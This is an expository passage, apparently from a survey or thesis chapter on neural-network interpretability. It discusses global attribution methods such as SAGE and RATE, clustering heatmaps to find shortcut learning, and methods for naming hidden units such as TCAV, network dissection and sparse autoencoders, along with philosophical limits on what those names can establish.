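SHAP values can also divide up a model's error instead of its output. Lundberg and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts how long hospital procedures last. They deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The change was not noticeable in the model's overall error, but the error scores for one of the rooms jumped at the point of the swap.

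The average of such error scores over a dataset is a global method in its own right. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, call it SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importance). For a set of variables $S$, they define predictive power as the reduction in error from knowing those variables:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\bar f, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr].$$

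Here $Y$ is the correct answer, $\ell$ measures the error, $\bar f$ is the model's mean output, and $f_S(X_S)$ is its expected output given only the variables in $S$. The Shapley formula then divides the model's total predictive power among the variables.

For XOR with squared error, always predicting the mean of ½ gives an error of ¼. Knowing one variable doesn't reduce this error, but knowing both removes it, so the variable added second is credited with the whole ¼. Averaged over both orders, each variable scores ⅛. For AND, the starting error is 3/16. The first variable added removes 1/16 and the second removes 2/16, so each averages 3/32.

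These scores have a clearer meaning than the permutation scores. Under XOR the permutation scores add up to 1, four times the error that knowing the variables removes, because shuffling a variable can give the network a wrong value rather than just withholding the right one. But SAGE doesn't recover the rule either. For any rule that treats two variables alike, if the network makes no errors, each variable gets half the variance of the output. AND and OR have the same variance, so they again get the same scores.

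Covert and colleagues tested how well the scores reflect predictive power. They drew several thousand subsets of variables from each of five datasets, retrained a model on each subset, and compared its performance with the total score of the variables in that subset. The correlations for SAGE ranged from 0.994 on bank marketing data to 0.487 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Permutation importance did nearly as well (0.992 and 0.486 on the same two datasets), and slightly better on one of the other three. SAGE had a clearer advantage in speed over averaging local scores, which took between a hundred and ten thousand times as many runs of the model to reach the same values. Anyone who wants only the average therefore has no reason to compute local scores.

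A positive SAGE score means a variable makes the model more accurate. It doesn't show whether the variable raises or lowers the output, or whether the improvement comes from a small subgroup. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) adds that SAGE can give importance to variables the model never uses, because they are correlated with variables it does use. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and a network copies $x_1$. If both are on half the time, SAGE as defined above gives each variable ⅛, the same scores as for XOR.

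In practice, Covert and colleagues' software uses the marginal version, which ignores such correlations and changes the scores for the copying network to (¼, 0). They accept that this version reflects the model's mechanism better, but would prefer to avoid the unrealistic inputs it creates. Sarpong and Commey warn against using these scores to decide which variables to keep in a new model. They cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that Shapley's conditions don't guarantee a good choice.

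### RATE

Covert and colleagues' method works on any model. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Through Variable Importance* (Ish-Horowicz, Udwin and colleagues, 2020) adapts a global score called RATE (RelATive cEntrality) to deep networks. Crawford and colleagues introduced RATE in 2019 for Gaussian process regression, a different kind of statistical model. The adapted version requires a network whose output comes with a measure of uncertainty. The paper's network has a probability distribution, instead of a single value, for each weight in the last layer.

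1. Compute each variable's covariance with the network's output $f$ over the dataset, $\tilde\beta_j = \mathrm{cov}(x_j, f)$. This effect size is positive if the output tends to be higher when the variable is higher. It has a distribution of its own, because the weights do.
2. Suppose that $\tilde\beta_j$ is zero, and measure how much this changes the distribution of all the other effect sizes. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KLD}_j$, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
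3. Divide by the total, $\gamma_j = \mathrm{KLD}_j / \sum_k \mathrm{KLD}_k$, so that the scores are shares that add up to 1.

Ish-Horowicz and colleagues intend this to account for interactions, but the first step can miss them. Under XOR, the output averages ½ whether $x_1$ is on or off, so its covariance with $x_1$ is zero. In practice they approximate the divergence with a formula proportional to the square of the average effect size, so the approximation is zero too. If a dataset had other variables with ordinary effects, $x_1$ and $x_2$ would each get a share of zero, even though the output depended on both. Under AND, the covariance is ⅛, so both variables would get a nonzero share.

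Their simulations could not have exposed this, because every variable that affected the outcome had an effect of its own. The data had 100 variables, of which 30 affected the outcome and 20 of those also interacted in pairs. The researchers measured how reliably each method ranked those 30 above the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 10,000 examples and a numerical outcome, RATE scored 0.90, while a rival method that trains gradient boosted trees to imitate the network and then ranks the variables in the trees scored 0.94. With 100,000 examples both scored 0.97, and RATE was about a hundred times faster.

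They also applied RATE to a network that classified 50,000 film reviews as positive or negative from the presence of 1,000 common words. The ten highest-scoring words included "bad", "worst" and "awful" but also "great" and "love". Each score is a share and can't be negative, so the scores don't show that "great" and "awful" push the output in opposite directions. Readers can infer this from what the words mean, but they can't do the same for the gene *Sgcz*, which ranked highest when the researchers used a grouped version of RATE to study body mass index in mice.

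### Interaction scores

A defender of the third position can reply that one number per variable was always too few. Lundberg and colleagues propose SHAP interaction values, which divide an output among pairs of variables as well as single ones. With two variables, the interaction is

$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing),$$

where $v$ is the model's expected output, as in SHAP. This is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't explain. Taking half of it away from each variable's Shapley value leaves that variable's main effect. The three rules now look different:

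| Rule | Main effect of an input that is on | Main effect of an input that is off | Interaction when the inputs are equal | Interaction when they differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | −½ | ½ |
| AND | ¼ | −¼ | ¼ | −¼ |
| OR | ¼ | −¼ | −¼ | ¼ |

Adding the average output to the relevant entries gives the correct output for every input. The XOR row shows that neither loan matters by itself and that approval depends on whether the two differ, which is the rule. Scores can therefore make real progress toward an account of the whole model, but this depends on keeping their signs, because the mean absolute values for AND and OR are all ¼ and can't distinguish the two rules.

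The method also found patterns in medical data. The mortality model gave men a higher risk than women at every age, which hid how the gap changed with age. The interaction between age and sex showed that the gap was widest at about 60. In the kidney disease model, a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when blood urea nitrogen was also high.

However, scores for pairs are not always enough. Suppose a rule with three inputs outputs 1 when an odd number of them are on, and 0 otherwise. Knowing any two inputs leaves the expected output at ½, so no pair has an effect without the third. Yet at (1,1,1) the interaction values give each pair ¼ and each single input a main effect of −1/12. These values add up to ½, the gap between the output and its average, but a reader who took them literally would conclude that each input lowers the output and each pair raises it. Scores for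 triples would fix this case but would fail in the same way on a similar rule with four inputs.

There are also too many pairs to read. The 333 variables in the kidney data form 55,278 pairs, and Lundberg and colleagues estimate that calculating their interactions with a model-agnostic method would have taken more than three years of processor time. Their faster method relies on the structure of decision trees, so it doesn't help with a neural network.

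### Why pixels are harder to average

Every method so far assumes that a variable means the same thing in each case. Blood pressure and the presence of the word "awful" do, but the pixel in row 40, column 60 may show fur in one photograph and snow in the next.

Suppose a network takes a strip of ten pixels and outputs 1 if any of them is bright. Each image has one bright pixel in a random position. With a black baseline, the local scores correctly give the bright pixel 1 and the others 0. Averaged over many images, every position scores 0.1. The average correctly shows that the positions matter equally, but it no longer shows that the network responds to a bright pixel wherever it appears, which was obvious from a few separate heatmaps.

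Averaging works better when the images line up. Ish-Horowicz and colleagues ranked the pixels for a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, all centred in their images. The important pixels formed a vertical patch in the centre, where the stroke of a one falls, and a ring around it, where the stroke of a zero falls. Medical scans are often aligned as well, but the researchers found RATE difficult to run with more than about 10,000 variables, and a good scan may have a million pixels. They also advise against using RATE on text when each variable stands for a position in the sentence, because the same position can hold unrelated words in different sentences, just as the same pixel can show unrelated things in different photographs.

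Another solution is to replace pixels with properties that keep their meaning across images, such as the symmetry of a mole. In *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, Reimers, Runge and Denzler test whether such a property matters to a network in general. They check whether the property and the output are statistically related among images with the same correct label. A correlation across all images isn't enough, since the property may merely accompany the correct label.

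They tried this on a tiny network that could detect only one small pattern, in images where seven patterns each identified the correct class. Each pattern's presence explained at least 97.8% of the variation in the output, but only the pattern the network used passed their test. They also found that a classifier of skin lesion photographs used symmetry to identify seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, but not to identify melanoma.

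This is a global result with a clear meaning, and it needs no access to the network's internals. But someone has to think of the property first, and the test shows only that the property is relevant, not how. The test can also miss a variable that matters. Network A outputs the correct label on all four of its inputs, so its output does not vary among inputs with the same label, and neither loan would pass the test.

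### Clustering heatmaps

When nobody knows which property to test, grouping similar explanations may reveal one. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) grouped 2,000 people from census records by their SHAP values to find groups that a model predicted to have high incomes for similar reasons. Ordinary clustering on the raw features requires deciding how many years of age count as much as a year of education. SHAP values avoid that problem because they are all in the units of the model's output.

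Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the idea to images in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of the person asking the questions. The researchers wanted to find networks that were right for similarly bad reasons. Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), works as follows:

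1. Make a heatmap for every image of interest. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score back through the network to the pixels.
2. Shrink the heatmaps by adding up the scores within each square of a coarse grid, so that small shifts in position matter less.
3. Measure how similar each heatmap is to the others, and group them by spectral clustering, which looks for sets of items with strong links to one another.
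4. Look at the images in each group and work out what they have in common.

The best-known discovery was a group of horse photographs that a classifier had recognised by the photographer's watermark. When applied to a network that played the Atari games Breakout and Video Pinball, the method also picked out phases of play that the researchers had previously found by hand. Clustering the game frames showed these phases less clearly, so the heatmaps added information that wasn't obvious from the inputs.

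*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports a more controlled test. Half of the handwritten zeros were red and all the other digits were white, so a network could recognise a zero by its colour or its shape. The heatmaps for the zeros fell into two clear groups, one for each strategy. Averaging the heatmaps would have blended the two groups, and a person who looked at only a few white zeros would have concluded that the network was fine.

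Clustering therefore recovers subgroups that averaging hides, but the number of groups it finds depends on how the scores were computed. Network A outputs 1 for the inputs (1,0) and (0,1). With a baseline of (0,0), their Shapley scores are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which suggests that the network uses a different strategy for each input. With the uniform baseline, both inputs score (0.25, 0.25), which suggests a single strategy. The network is the same in both cases, and neither set of scores contains its rule that the output is 1 when exactly one feature is on. A person could work out that rule by looking at the inputs in a group, but she could do the same without the scores by looking at the inputs for which the output is 1.

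Pixel positions cause trouble here too, because two heatmaps look alike only if they highlight similar places. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Ensuring medical AI safety* with a network that detects melanoma in photographs of skin. They had added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to some of the melanoma images. Other images contained rulers, which doctors place beside suspicious moles. By clustering the heatmaps, they found the circle, which was always in the same place, but the ruler images were scattered across the plot.

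Pahde and colleagues then clustered scores from a hidden layer, as Anders and colleagues had proposed in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019). For each hidden feature, they kept only the highest score in the image and discarded its position. The rulers now formed a group of their own. So the most successful extension to the whole model, at least for images, scored what the network had computed from the inputs rather than the inputs themselves, which gives up the advantage of being model-agnostic.

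The groups only suggest possible flaws. An unusual group may reflect a sound strategy that the network rarely needs, so Pahde and colleagues want medical experts to inspect each group. A flaw that affects most of the images may not look unusual. To confirm that their networks relied on the planted cues, the researchers added the cues to test images of every class and measured accuracy again. The black circle reduced it from 87% to 28%. A fake timestamp on images of the digestive tract reduced it from 97% to 62%, and the timestamp was one of the cues that hadn't clearly stood out when they looked for outliers among the hidden features.

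## Whether a score on a hidden feature can say what it represents

When Pahde and colleagues clustered scores from a hidden layer, the skin photographs with rulers formed a group, but a person had to look at the photographs to see that they shared rulers. Scores on inputs don't need this step. The bank decided that $x_1$ records a car loan before it trained the network, so a score for $x_1$ is a score for the car loan. Nobody decides what a hidden unit will represent, because training sets its weights, and its only label is its position in a layer.

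### Conductance

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) introduced conductance, which adapts integrated gradients to hidden units. A unit's conductance is the sum, over the inputs, of the part of each input's score that passes through the unit. For network A, the small XOR network, the terms at (1,1) with baseline (0,0) are as follows.

| | Through $h_1$ | Through $h_2$ | Input's total |
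|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Unit's total | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Integrated gradients gave both inputs a score of zero here because each loan raises the output by 1 through the first unit and lowers it by 1 through the second, as the table shows.

Researchers had often used simpler measures of a unit's importance, such as its activation. At (1,1) the activations are 2 and 1, both positive, even though $h_2$ lowers the output. Multiplying each activation by the gradient corrects the sign but, like the plain gradient, assigns no importance to a unit whose effect has levelled off. Conductance avoids this problem in the same way as integrated gradients.

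*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that total conductance is equivalent to integrated gradients along a path through the hidden layer. The path consists of the values the hidden activations take as the input moves from the baseline. Conductance attributes the output to these activations as if they were the inputs, so it is the same kind of score as before, computed further inside the network.

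Conductance does identify units that the network uses. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested it on an Inception image classifier with 5,484 filters, each a group of units that apply the same weights at different positions in the image. For 100 photographs, they deleted high-scoring filters one at a time and measured how much the score for the predicted label dropped. The drop had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and only 0.07 with activation. Gradient times activation reached 0.92, though they consider that figure inflated because deleting one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. On average, deleting 3.7 filters was enough to change the predicted label. With an earlier measure, which leaves out how strongly the inputs drive each unit, deleting the ten highest-scoring filters changed the label for only five of the photographs.

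High-scoring filters were also useful for recognising a class. The researchers chose a few filters by their scores on training images, then trained a simple classifier to distinguish five labels using only those filters. The classifier averaged 87.8% accuracy with 20 filters chosen by conductance and 60.5% with 20 chosen by activation.

We can't tell from any of these numbers what a filter responds to. Dhamdhere and colleagues had to look at pictures to find that one filter highlighted glare and another highlighted red regions. They were reassured that a filter important for the label "cheeseburger" also scored highly on a photograph of a bagel, because the two foods look alike. But the filter might be responding to buns, to round brown objects, or to some pattern that has no name.

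They were more systematic with a network that classified sentences as positive or negative. They looked for units that handle negation by finding filters with high conductance for "not good" and "not bad", then ran about 4,000 sentences from film reviews through the network to see what else gave those filters high scores. The "not bad" filters mostly picked out other negations, such as "never boring". The "not good" filters also picked out sentences that merely weaken a claim, and a few that fitted neither description. They used conductance to find the filters, but had to read the sentences to decide whether "negation" described what the filters picked out.

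### Use and content

A relevance score on a hidden unit indicates whether the network uses the unit, not what the unit represents, and either can be known without the other. Suppose the bank's form also records the applicant's sex, and training adds a third hidden unit to network A that copies this entry but has an output weight of zero. An auditor could read every applicant's sex from this unit, but its relevance would be zero because it would have no effect on any decision. Conversely, someone who sees only the score of −2 for $h_2$ knows that the unit lowered the output by 2 but not what it detected.

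Even without the extra unit, network A's hidden layer distinguishes an applicant with no loans from one with both: its activations are (0,0) for the first and (2,1) for the second. But the output is 0 for both applicants. Finding information in a layer therefore doesn't show that the network's output depends on it.

To explain a network's output, we need to know both what a feature represents and whether the network uses it. Philosophers disagree about what else an explanation requires, but Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, draws some common conditions from their accounts. An explanation consists of statements that a person can understand, and it contains nothing irrelevant. He is writing about how scientists understand the world, not networks, but the conditions apply here too. "Unit 2 contributed −2" fails the first condition, because nobody knows what unit 2 represents.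 "The network encodes the applicant's sex" fails the second if the network doesn't use that information. "The network refused her because it detected both loans" meets both if it is true.

Duede (2023) argues in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that researchers often confuse two senses of "representation" that roughly match this distinction. A pattern of activity is a representation in the functional sense because of what it does to the network's behaviour, and in the relational sense because it corresponds to something in the world. Evidence that a pattern affects behaviour in this way is not necessarily evidence that it corresponds to anything in the world.

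### Finding out what a unit responds to

Several methods try to supply the missing content. Network dissection, introduced by Bau and colleagues in 2017, starts with images in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. For each channel of the network (the activations of one filter across an image), it compares the region $A$ where the channel is most active with the outlined region $C$ for each concept. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together:

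$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}.$$

The method names a channel after a concept if the channel matches that concept well enough. In a network trained to recognise places, the method found channels that detected airplanes, although the network's labels were for scenes such as "airfield" and "hangar".

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, points out that the threshold for a match was only 0.04 and that even the best examples shown reached only about 0.30. For two regions of the same size, a score of 0.04 means that they share less than 8% of their area, and a score of 0.30 means 46%. The matches weren't random, since Bau and colleagues found that they got worse when they mathematically rotated the channels into new combinations. But a unit whose active region overlaps only slightly with airplanes may not be an airplane detector.

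Feature visualisation, which needs no outlined images, starts from a random image and adjusts its pixels step by step to make a chosen unit more active. A person then interprets the result. Without extra constraints, the result often looks like noise, so researchers add penalties that favour natural-looking images. The picture therefore depends partly on those penalties and on the starting point. For a single unit, Freiesleben reproduces three such images, which look like cat heads, the fronts of cars and the bodies of bees.

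Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues reversed the procedure, starting from a concept and looking for it in the network. Their *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which works as follows:

1. Collect examples of a concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images. A few dozen examples can be enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations $a(x)$ in one layer.
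3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, $v_C$, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each image with the label $k$, measure how the label's score $g_k$ changes when the activations move slightly in that direction:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla g_k(a(x)) \cdot v_C.$$

The TCAV score is the share of the label's images for which this derivative is positive. A score of 0.9 for stripes and "zebra" would mean that moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90% of the zebra images. Any set of images produces some direction, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with new random images and keep the concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. They found sensible associations, such as red with fire engines and stripes with zebras.

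TCAV comes closer to an adequate explanation than conductance does, because the user chooses the concept and the derivative measures its effect on the output. That may be why, in the user study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, it was the only explanation that led people who knew about spurious cues to reject the flawed model. But *Best of both worlds* (2021) notes that a large derivative doesn't measure how much the concept contributed to a decision. TCAV's derivative has the same weakness as the plain gradient, which can be zero for an input that determined the output.

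The direction can also be wrong. Suppose someone uses TCAV to test whether having both loans counts against approval in network A. The hidden activations are (2,1) for the applicant with both loans and (0,0) or (1,0) for everyone else. Many straight lines separate (2,1) from the other two points.

| Concept direction | Separates the examples? | Change in output along it | TCAV score for "approved" |
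|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Perfectly | −2 | 0 |
| (1, 1), scaled to length 1 | Perfectly | −0.71 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | Perfectly | 1 | 1 |

The first two directions indicate that having both loans always counts against approval, while the third indicates that it always counts in favour. Choosing the direction with the widest gap between the examples would select the second, but the classifier's accuracy doesn't rule out the third. Repeating the procedure would reveal a direction that changed from run to run, but not one that was wrong every time.

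A simpler way to get scores with names is to score human-readable properties instead of hidden units. *Latent SHAP* (Bitton, Malach and colleagues, 2022) explains a classifier of facial attractiveness with properties such as "smiling" and "wearing earrings". The user supplies a function that lists the properties of any image. The method estimates the classifier's output for each combination of properties from the classifier's outputs on images with similar properties, then computes Shapley values from these estimates. The scores are easy to read, but the names come from the user's function, and the method relies on a statistical relationship between the properties and the pixels. A property could therefore get a high score merely because it tends to accompany whatever the network detects.

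Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations*, address this by considering changes to the property itself. They ask how likely it is that adding the property would produce the outcome when neither is present. This requires a causal model of how the properties affect one another and a way of producing the altered image. If the causal model is wrong, the explanation may be wrong too. Neither method identifies what any particular hidden unit represents.

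### Units with several meanings

The unit that produced cats, cars and bees is a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several apparently unrelated things. A relevance score for such a unit is hard to interpret even if all the unit's meanings are known, because the score doesn't show which of them was present.

One proposed reason is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by using overlapping directions. For example, two units can represent three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart and usually only one feature is present at a time. Each unit then helps represent more than one feature.

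Sparse autoencoders try to recover the separate features. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations $a$ of one layer from a longer list of features $z$, of which only a few should be active at once:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d z + b_d.$$

In the basic version, training minimises

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k,$$

where the first term penalises errors in the reconstruction $\hat a$ and the second penalises activity in the features. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction in the original layer, with its length fixed at 1 so that the network can't avoid the second penalty by making $z$ small and the directions long. The hope is that an activation pattern with many mixed causes will break down into a few features with one meaning each.

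Network A doesn't need more features than units, but it illustrates the penalty's effect. Its hidden layer takes only three values across the four inputs: (0,0), (1,0) and (2,1). Among exact reconstructions, the penalty is smallest when each of the two nonzero values has its own feature. One feature is then active when an applicant has exactly one loan, and the other when she has both. The first adds 1 to the output, while the second adds nothing because its contributions of 2 and −2 cancel.

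The new features are much easier to interpret than the original units, and they make the rule for approval obvious. But the scores at (1,1) have changed from 2 and −2 to 0 and 0, so they no longer show that the network counts the loans and then cancels the count. A hidden feature's score therefore depends on how an analyst divides the layer into features, much as an input's score depends on the baseline.

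The features a sparse autoencoder finds come without labels. A person or another AI model usually labels them by looking at the inputs that activate each one most strongly, and this step has the same weaknesses as before.

### Concept relevance propagation

Concept relevance propagation, published in 2023, is designed to show both how much a network uses a hidden channel and what that channel represents. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which produced the heatmaps in the previous section. At a chosen hidden layer, it passes relevance back through one channel and blocks the others, so the heatmap shows which parts of the image contributed to the output through that channel. The heatmap's values add up to the channel's share of the output.

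A companion method, relevance maximisation, indicates what the channel represents by finding the images in a dataset for which the channel was most relevant. Most earlier methods chose the images that activated it most. The two sets of images can differ, because a channel may respond strongly to something without affecting the decision.

The developers applied this to a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. An ordinary heatmap highlighted the bird's head but didn't show whether the network was responding to the shape or the colour there. The new method separated channels that the developers named "dots", "red spot" and "black eyes", and showed that the dotted texture on the body mattered most. They acknowledge that these names reflect their subjective reading of the example images.

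They also compared four channels that all responded to buttons. For a picture of a remote control, the channels for round buttons counted in favour of the correct label, while a channel for keyboard layouts counted against it. For a laptop, the pattern was nearly reversed. Judged by activations alone, the four channels might have seemed like duplicates. Relevance added to the description of their content by showing which differences between these similar features the network relied on.

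In another test, the description of a channel depended on which examples were chosen. The channel contributed to the label "safe" for a photograph with a watermark. It seemed to detect white strokes in the images that activated it most strongly, but written characters in the images for which it was most relevant. It also helped the network recognise other objects whose photographs often had watermarks, including mops and can openers, but in pictures of pumas it picked out the whiskers, and in pictures of spiderwebs, the web. "White strokes" covers all these cases, but "written characters" better describes the flaw that a developer would want to fix. Deleting the channel might make the network worse at recognising pumas.

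The method's developers also ran a user study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 25 people for each type of explanation. Participants saw explanations for two image classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a black border around the picture. They judged whether the border had affected the prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
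| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. People who saw integrated gradients did little better than chance but were the most confident, at about 77%. The new explanations produced the best judgements but got the lowest ratings for clarity. This is good evidence that examples and separate heatmaps help people check a suspected cue. But participants knew which cue to look for, and a black border is easy to recognise, so the study didn't test whether people can correctly name a feature that nobody has suspected.

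### Concepts that fit the same examples

All these methods use examples to identify a concept, either by collecting them in advance or by inspecting what a unit responds to. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that examples can't determine which concept has been identified. He distinguishes a concept's extension, the set of things it applies to, from its meaning. A collection of examples is only part of an extension, and many concepts with different meanings can apply to the same examples.

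Räz borrows two arguments from the philosophy of science and language. Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument is that the best explanation on a list may still be false if the true one isn't on the list. Network dissection has this problem because it can only choose from concepts that someone has outlined. Letting people inspect the images removes the fixed list but runs into W. V. Quine's indeterminacy of reference. Räz suggests that where we see a plane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

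TCAV lets the user add as many examples as she likes, which helps, but the examples may still share more than she intended. In Freiesleben's example, the balls are the only orange objects in a set of basketball pictures, so the resulting direction could stand for "orange" instead of "basketball". Similarly, when Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction learned from photographs of CEOs, the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs wear suits and ties.

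When its inputs are 0 or 1, the second hidden unit in network A, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, is active only if both are 1. "Has both a car loan and a student loan" is the more obvious name for this unit, but "has more than one loan in total" fits the four possible cases equally well.

Now suppose the bank starts recording the number of loans of each kind, and a woman with two car loans and no student loan applies. Her input is (2,0), for which $h_2$ is 1 and the output is 0. Going by the name "both kinds of loan", we would expect $h_2$ to be 0 and the output to be 2, so the name was wrong, even though it fit every earlier example. Relevance scores wouldn't have helped, because with baseline (0,0) the hidden units score 2 and −2 at (2,0), just as they do at (1,1).

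Someone who can read the unit's weights doesn't need more examples, because the formula shows that $h_2$ responds to the total. This works here because we already know what each input means. In a deep network, most units receive their inputs from other hidden units, whose meanings we would also have to work out.

Räz proposes two remedies. The first is robustness analysis, which means checking whether methods with different weaknesses identify the same concept. Feature visualisation relies on optimisation and TCAV doesn't, so if they agree, a flaw in the optimisation is unlikely to be the reason. He accepts that this can only make the methods more reliable, and that it is only as good as the methods being combined. For $h_2$, it would fail if every method used inputs between 0 and 1. Dissection would find a perfect match with "both kinds of loan", and feature visualisation would produce (1,1),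 the input in that range that activates $h_2$ most strongly, so both would support the wrong name.

Räz also proposes testing the methods on synthetic data with labels for intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures, as well as for the final classes. This would show how often a method finds the labelled concept. Researchers could also create cases that separate two possible names, as (2,0) does, although they would have to think of both names first. He sees a further difficulty in deciding which intermediate concepts to label.

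An underdetermined name can still be useful. The choice between the two names for $h_2$, like the choice between networks A and B, makes no difference until the inputs change. But people often want to know what a network represents because they expect unfamiliar inputs.

Räz also raises the possibility that features can't be understood one at a time. When a language has more colour words, the boundaries of the other colours shift too. He suggests that a network with limited room for its concepts may be similar, so that what one feature represents depends on which others the network has learned. He offers this as an analogy and admits that it is unclear whether limited room causes networks to compress their representations.

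### Whether there are human concepts to name

Underdetermination is a problem about which human concept fits the unit, so it presupposes that one does. Freiesleben doubts this, though he doesn't deny that networks learn some human concepts. Networks trained for one task often adapt easily to another, so they must have learned patterns that are useful beyond the original data, and TCAV results suggest that some of these are concepts people use. But changes to an image that are too slight for a person to see can make a network classify a panda as a gibbon, which suggests that it also relies on patterns people don't use. Some of these patterns are reliable. For example, a texture typical of sweaters can help identify sweaters even though nobody would describe a sweater that way.

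He is most sceptical of the idea that single units represent human concepts. On his definition, a part of a model represents a concept only if it meets two conditions:

- Coactivation: the part becomes active when the model is given instances of the concept.
- Functional role: removing or changing the part removes or changes what the concept does in the model's predictions.

These conditions cover content and use, and Freiesleben thinks the evidence for named units is weak on both. In one network, researchers linked as many as 37 units to "airplane", while only about a quarter of the dataset's concepts matched any unit. When researchers deleted units in a follow-up study, accuracy on the affected class fell by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case.

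This result can be correct even though Dhamdhere and colleagues found that deleting about four filters usually changes a prediction, since a network may rely on different filters for different pictures of the same thing. They chose the filters with the highest relevance for a particular photograph, whereas the other researchers studied units that matched named concepts, and measured accuracy over many images. Together, the results suggest that the units a network relies on most for a given image need not be the easiest to name.

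Networks also seem able to work well without nameable units. Freiesleben cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, who changed the training procedure to make units respond more or less selectively to one class. Increasing selectivity made the networks less accurate, and reducing it sometimes made them more accurate.

Network A's $h_2$ would pass Freiesleben's test for the concept "both loans", at least for inputs of 0 and 1. It is active only when both loans are present, and deleting it changes the output only in that case, from 0 to 2. But it would pass equally well for "more than one loan". Meeting both conditions is good evidence that a unit represents something the network uses, but it doesn't remove Räz's problem. Freiesleben says Räz believes these methods provide compelling evidence for concepts in individual units. This overstates Räz's view, since Räz calls the methods unreliable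 and says that concepts are often spread over many neurons.

Duede argues that the available evidence doesn't justify a general belief that units, groups of units or whole layers stand for individual aspects of the world. He compares deep networks with simplified models that physicists have used for fluids, in which particles move between points on a grid. Such a model can reproduce the overall flow even though the grid corresponds to nothing in a real fluid, so interpreting each point literally would lead to false conclusions. If networks are like this, a hidden feature may not represent any individual aspect of the world, even when a name seems to fit it.

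The doubts about single units are a reason to look for directions instead, as TCAV and sparse autoencoders do, but the features found this way may not have names. Bjøru and colleagues describe a trade-off that remained in 2026. Methods that use labelled examples look for concepts people already understand, while methods without labels find features that are important to the network but that people may not be able to interpret. They also warn that an explanation may seem easier to understand because it matches what people expected, which makes a familiar name attractive whether or not it is correct.

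## What happens when attribution is applied recursively

A hidden unit that nobody can name still has causes, and attribution can score those too. Recursive attribution scores the units that drove an output, then the units that drove those, and so on down to the input. People who take the third position hope that the resulting chain will amount to an account of the computation. For one input, the procedure is:

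1. Choose a baseline and score the units of the last hidden layer for their contributions to the output.
2. Treat every unit with a sizeable score as an output in its own right, and score the units in the layer below for their contributions to its activation.
3. Repeat until the scores reach the input variables.

Multiplying these scores along a path gives that path's contribution to the final output. If a unit contributed 4 to the output and one input supplied a quarter of the unit's activation, the path from that input through that unit contributed 1.

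At (1,1) with zero baselines, network A's hidden units contribute 2 and −2. Each unit's activation comes equally from the two inputs, so recursion gives each input +1 through $h_1$ and −1 through $h_2$. These four numbers are the same as those from conductance, and for each input they sum to 0, which is also its direct input score.

At this input, the path scores also distinguish network A from network B, the XOR network that compares its inputs. But for an applicant with only a car loan, the two networks have identical recursive scores, with a single path from $x_1$ through the first hidden unit and a score of 1. Even a complete recursion at one input may therefore not show whether a network is counting or comparing.

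The scores also don't show what $h_1$ or $h_2$ represents. The two units compute different functions, but their scores are divided between the same inputs in the same proportions. A unit that computed $2\min(x_1, x_2)$, which is zero unless both loans are present, would also reach 2 at (1,1), with that value split equally between the inputs. In a deeper network, going back a layer replaces one unnamed unit with many, and only the inputs have names.

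Every step also needs a baseline. Zero is convenient for network A because inputs of 0 produce hidden activations of 0. If the input baseline is (1,0) instead, $h_1$ has a baseline of 1, and the hidden scores at (1,1) change from 2 and −2 to 1 and −2.

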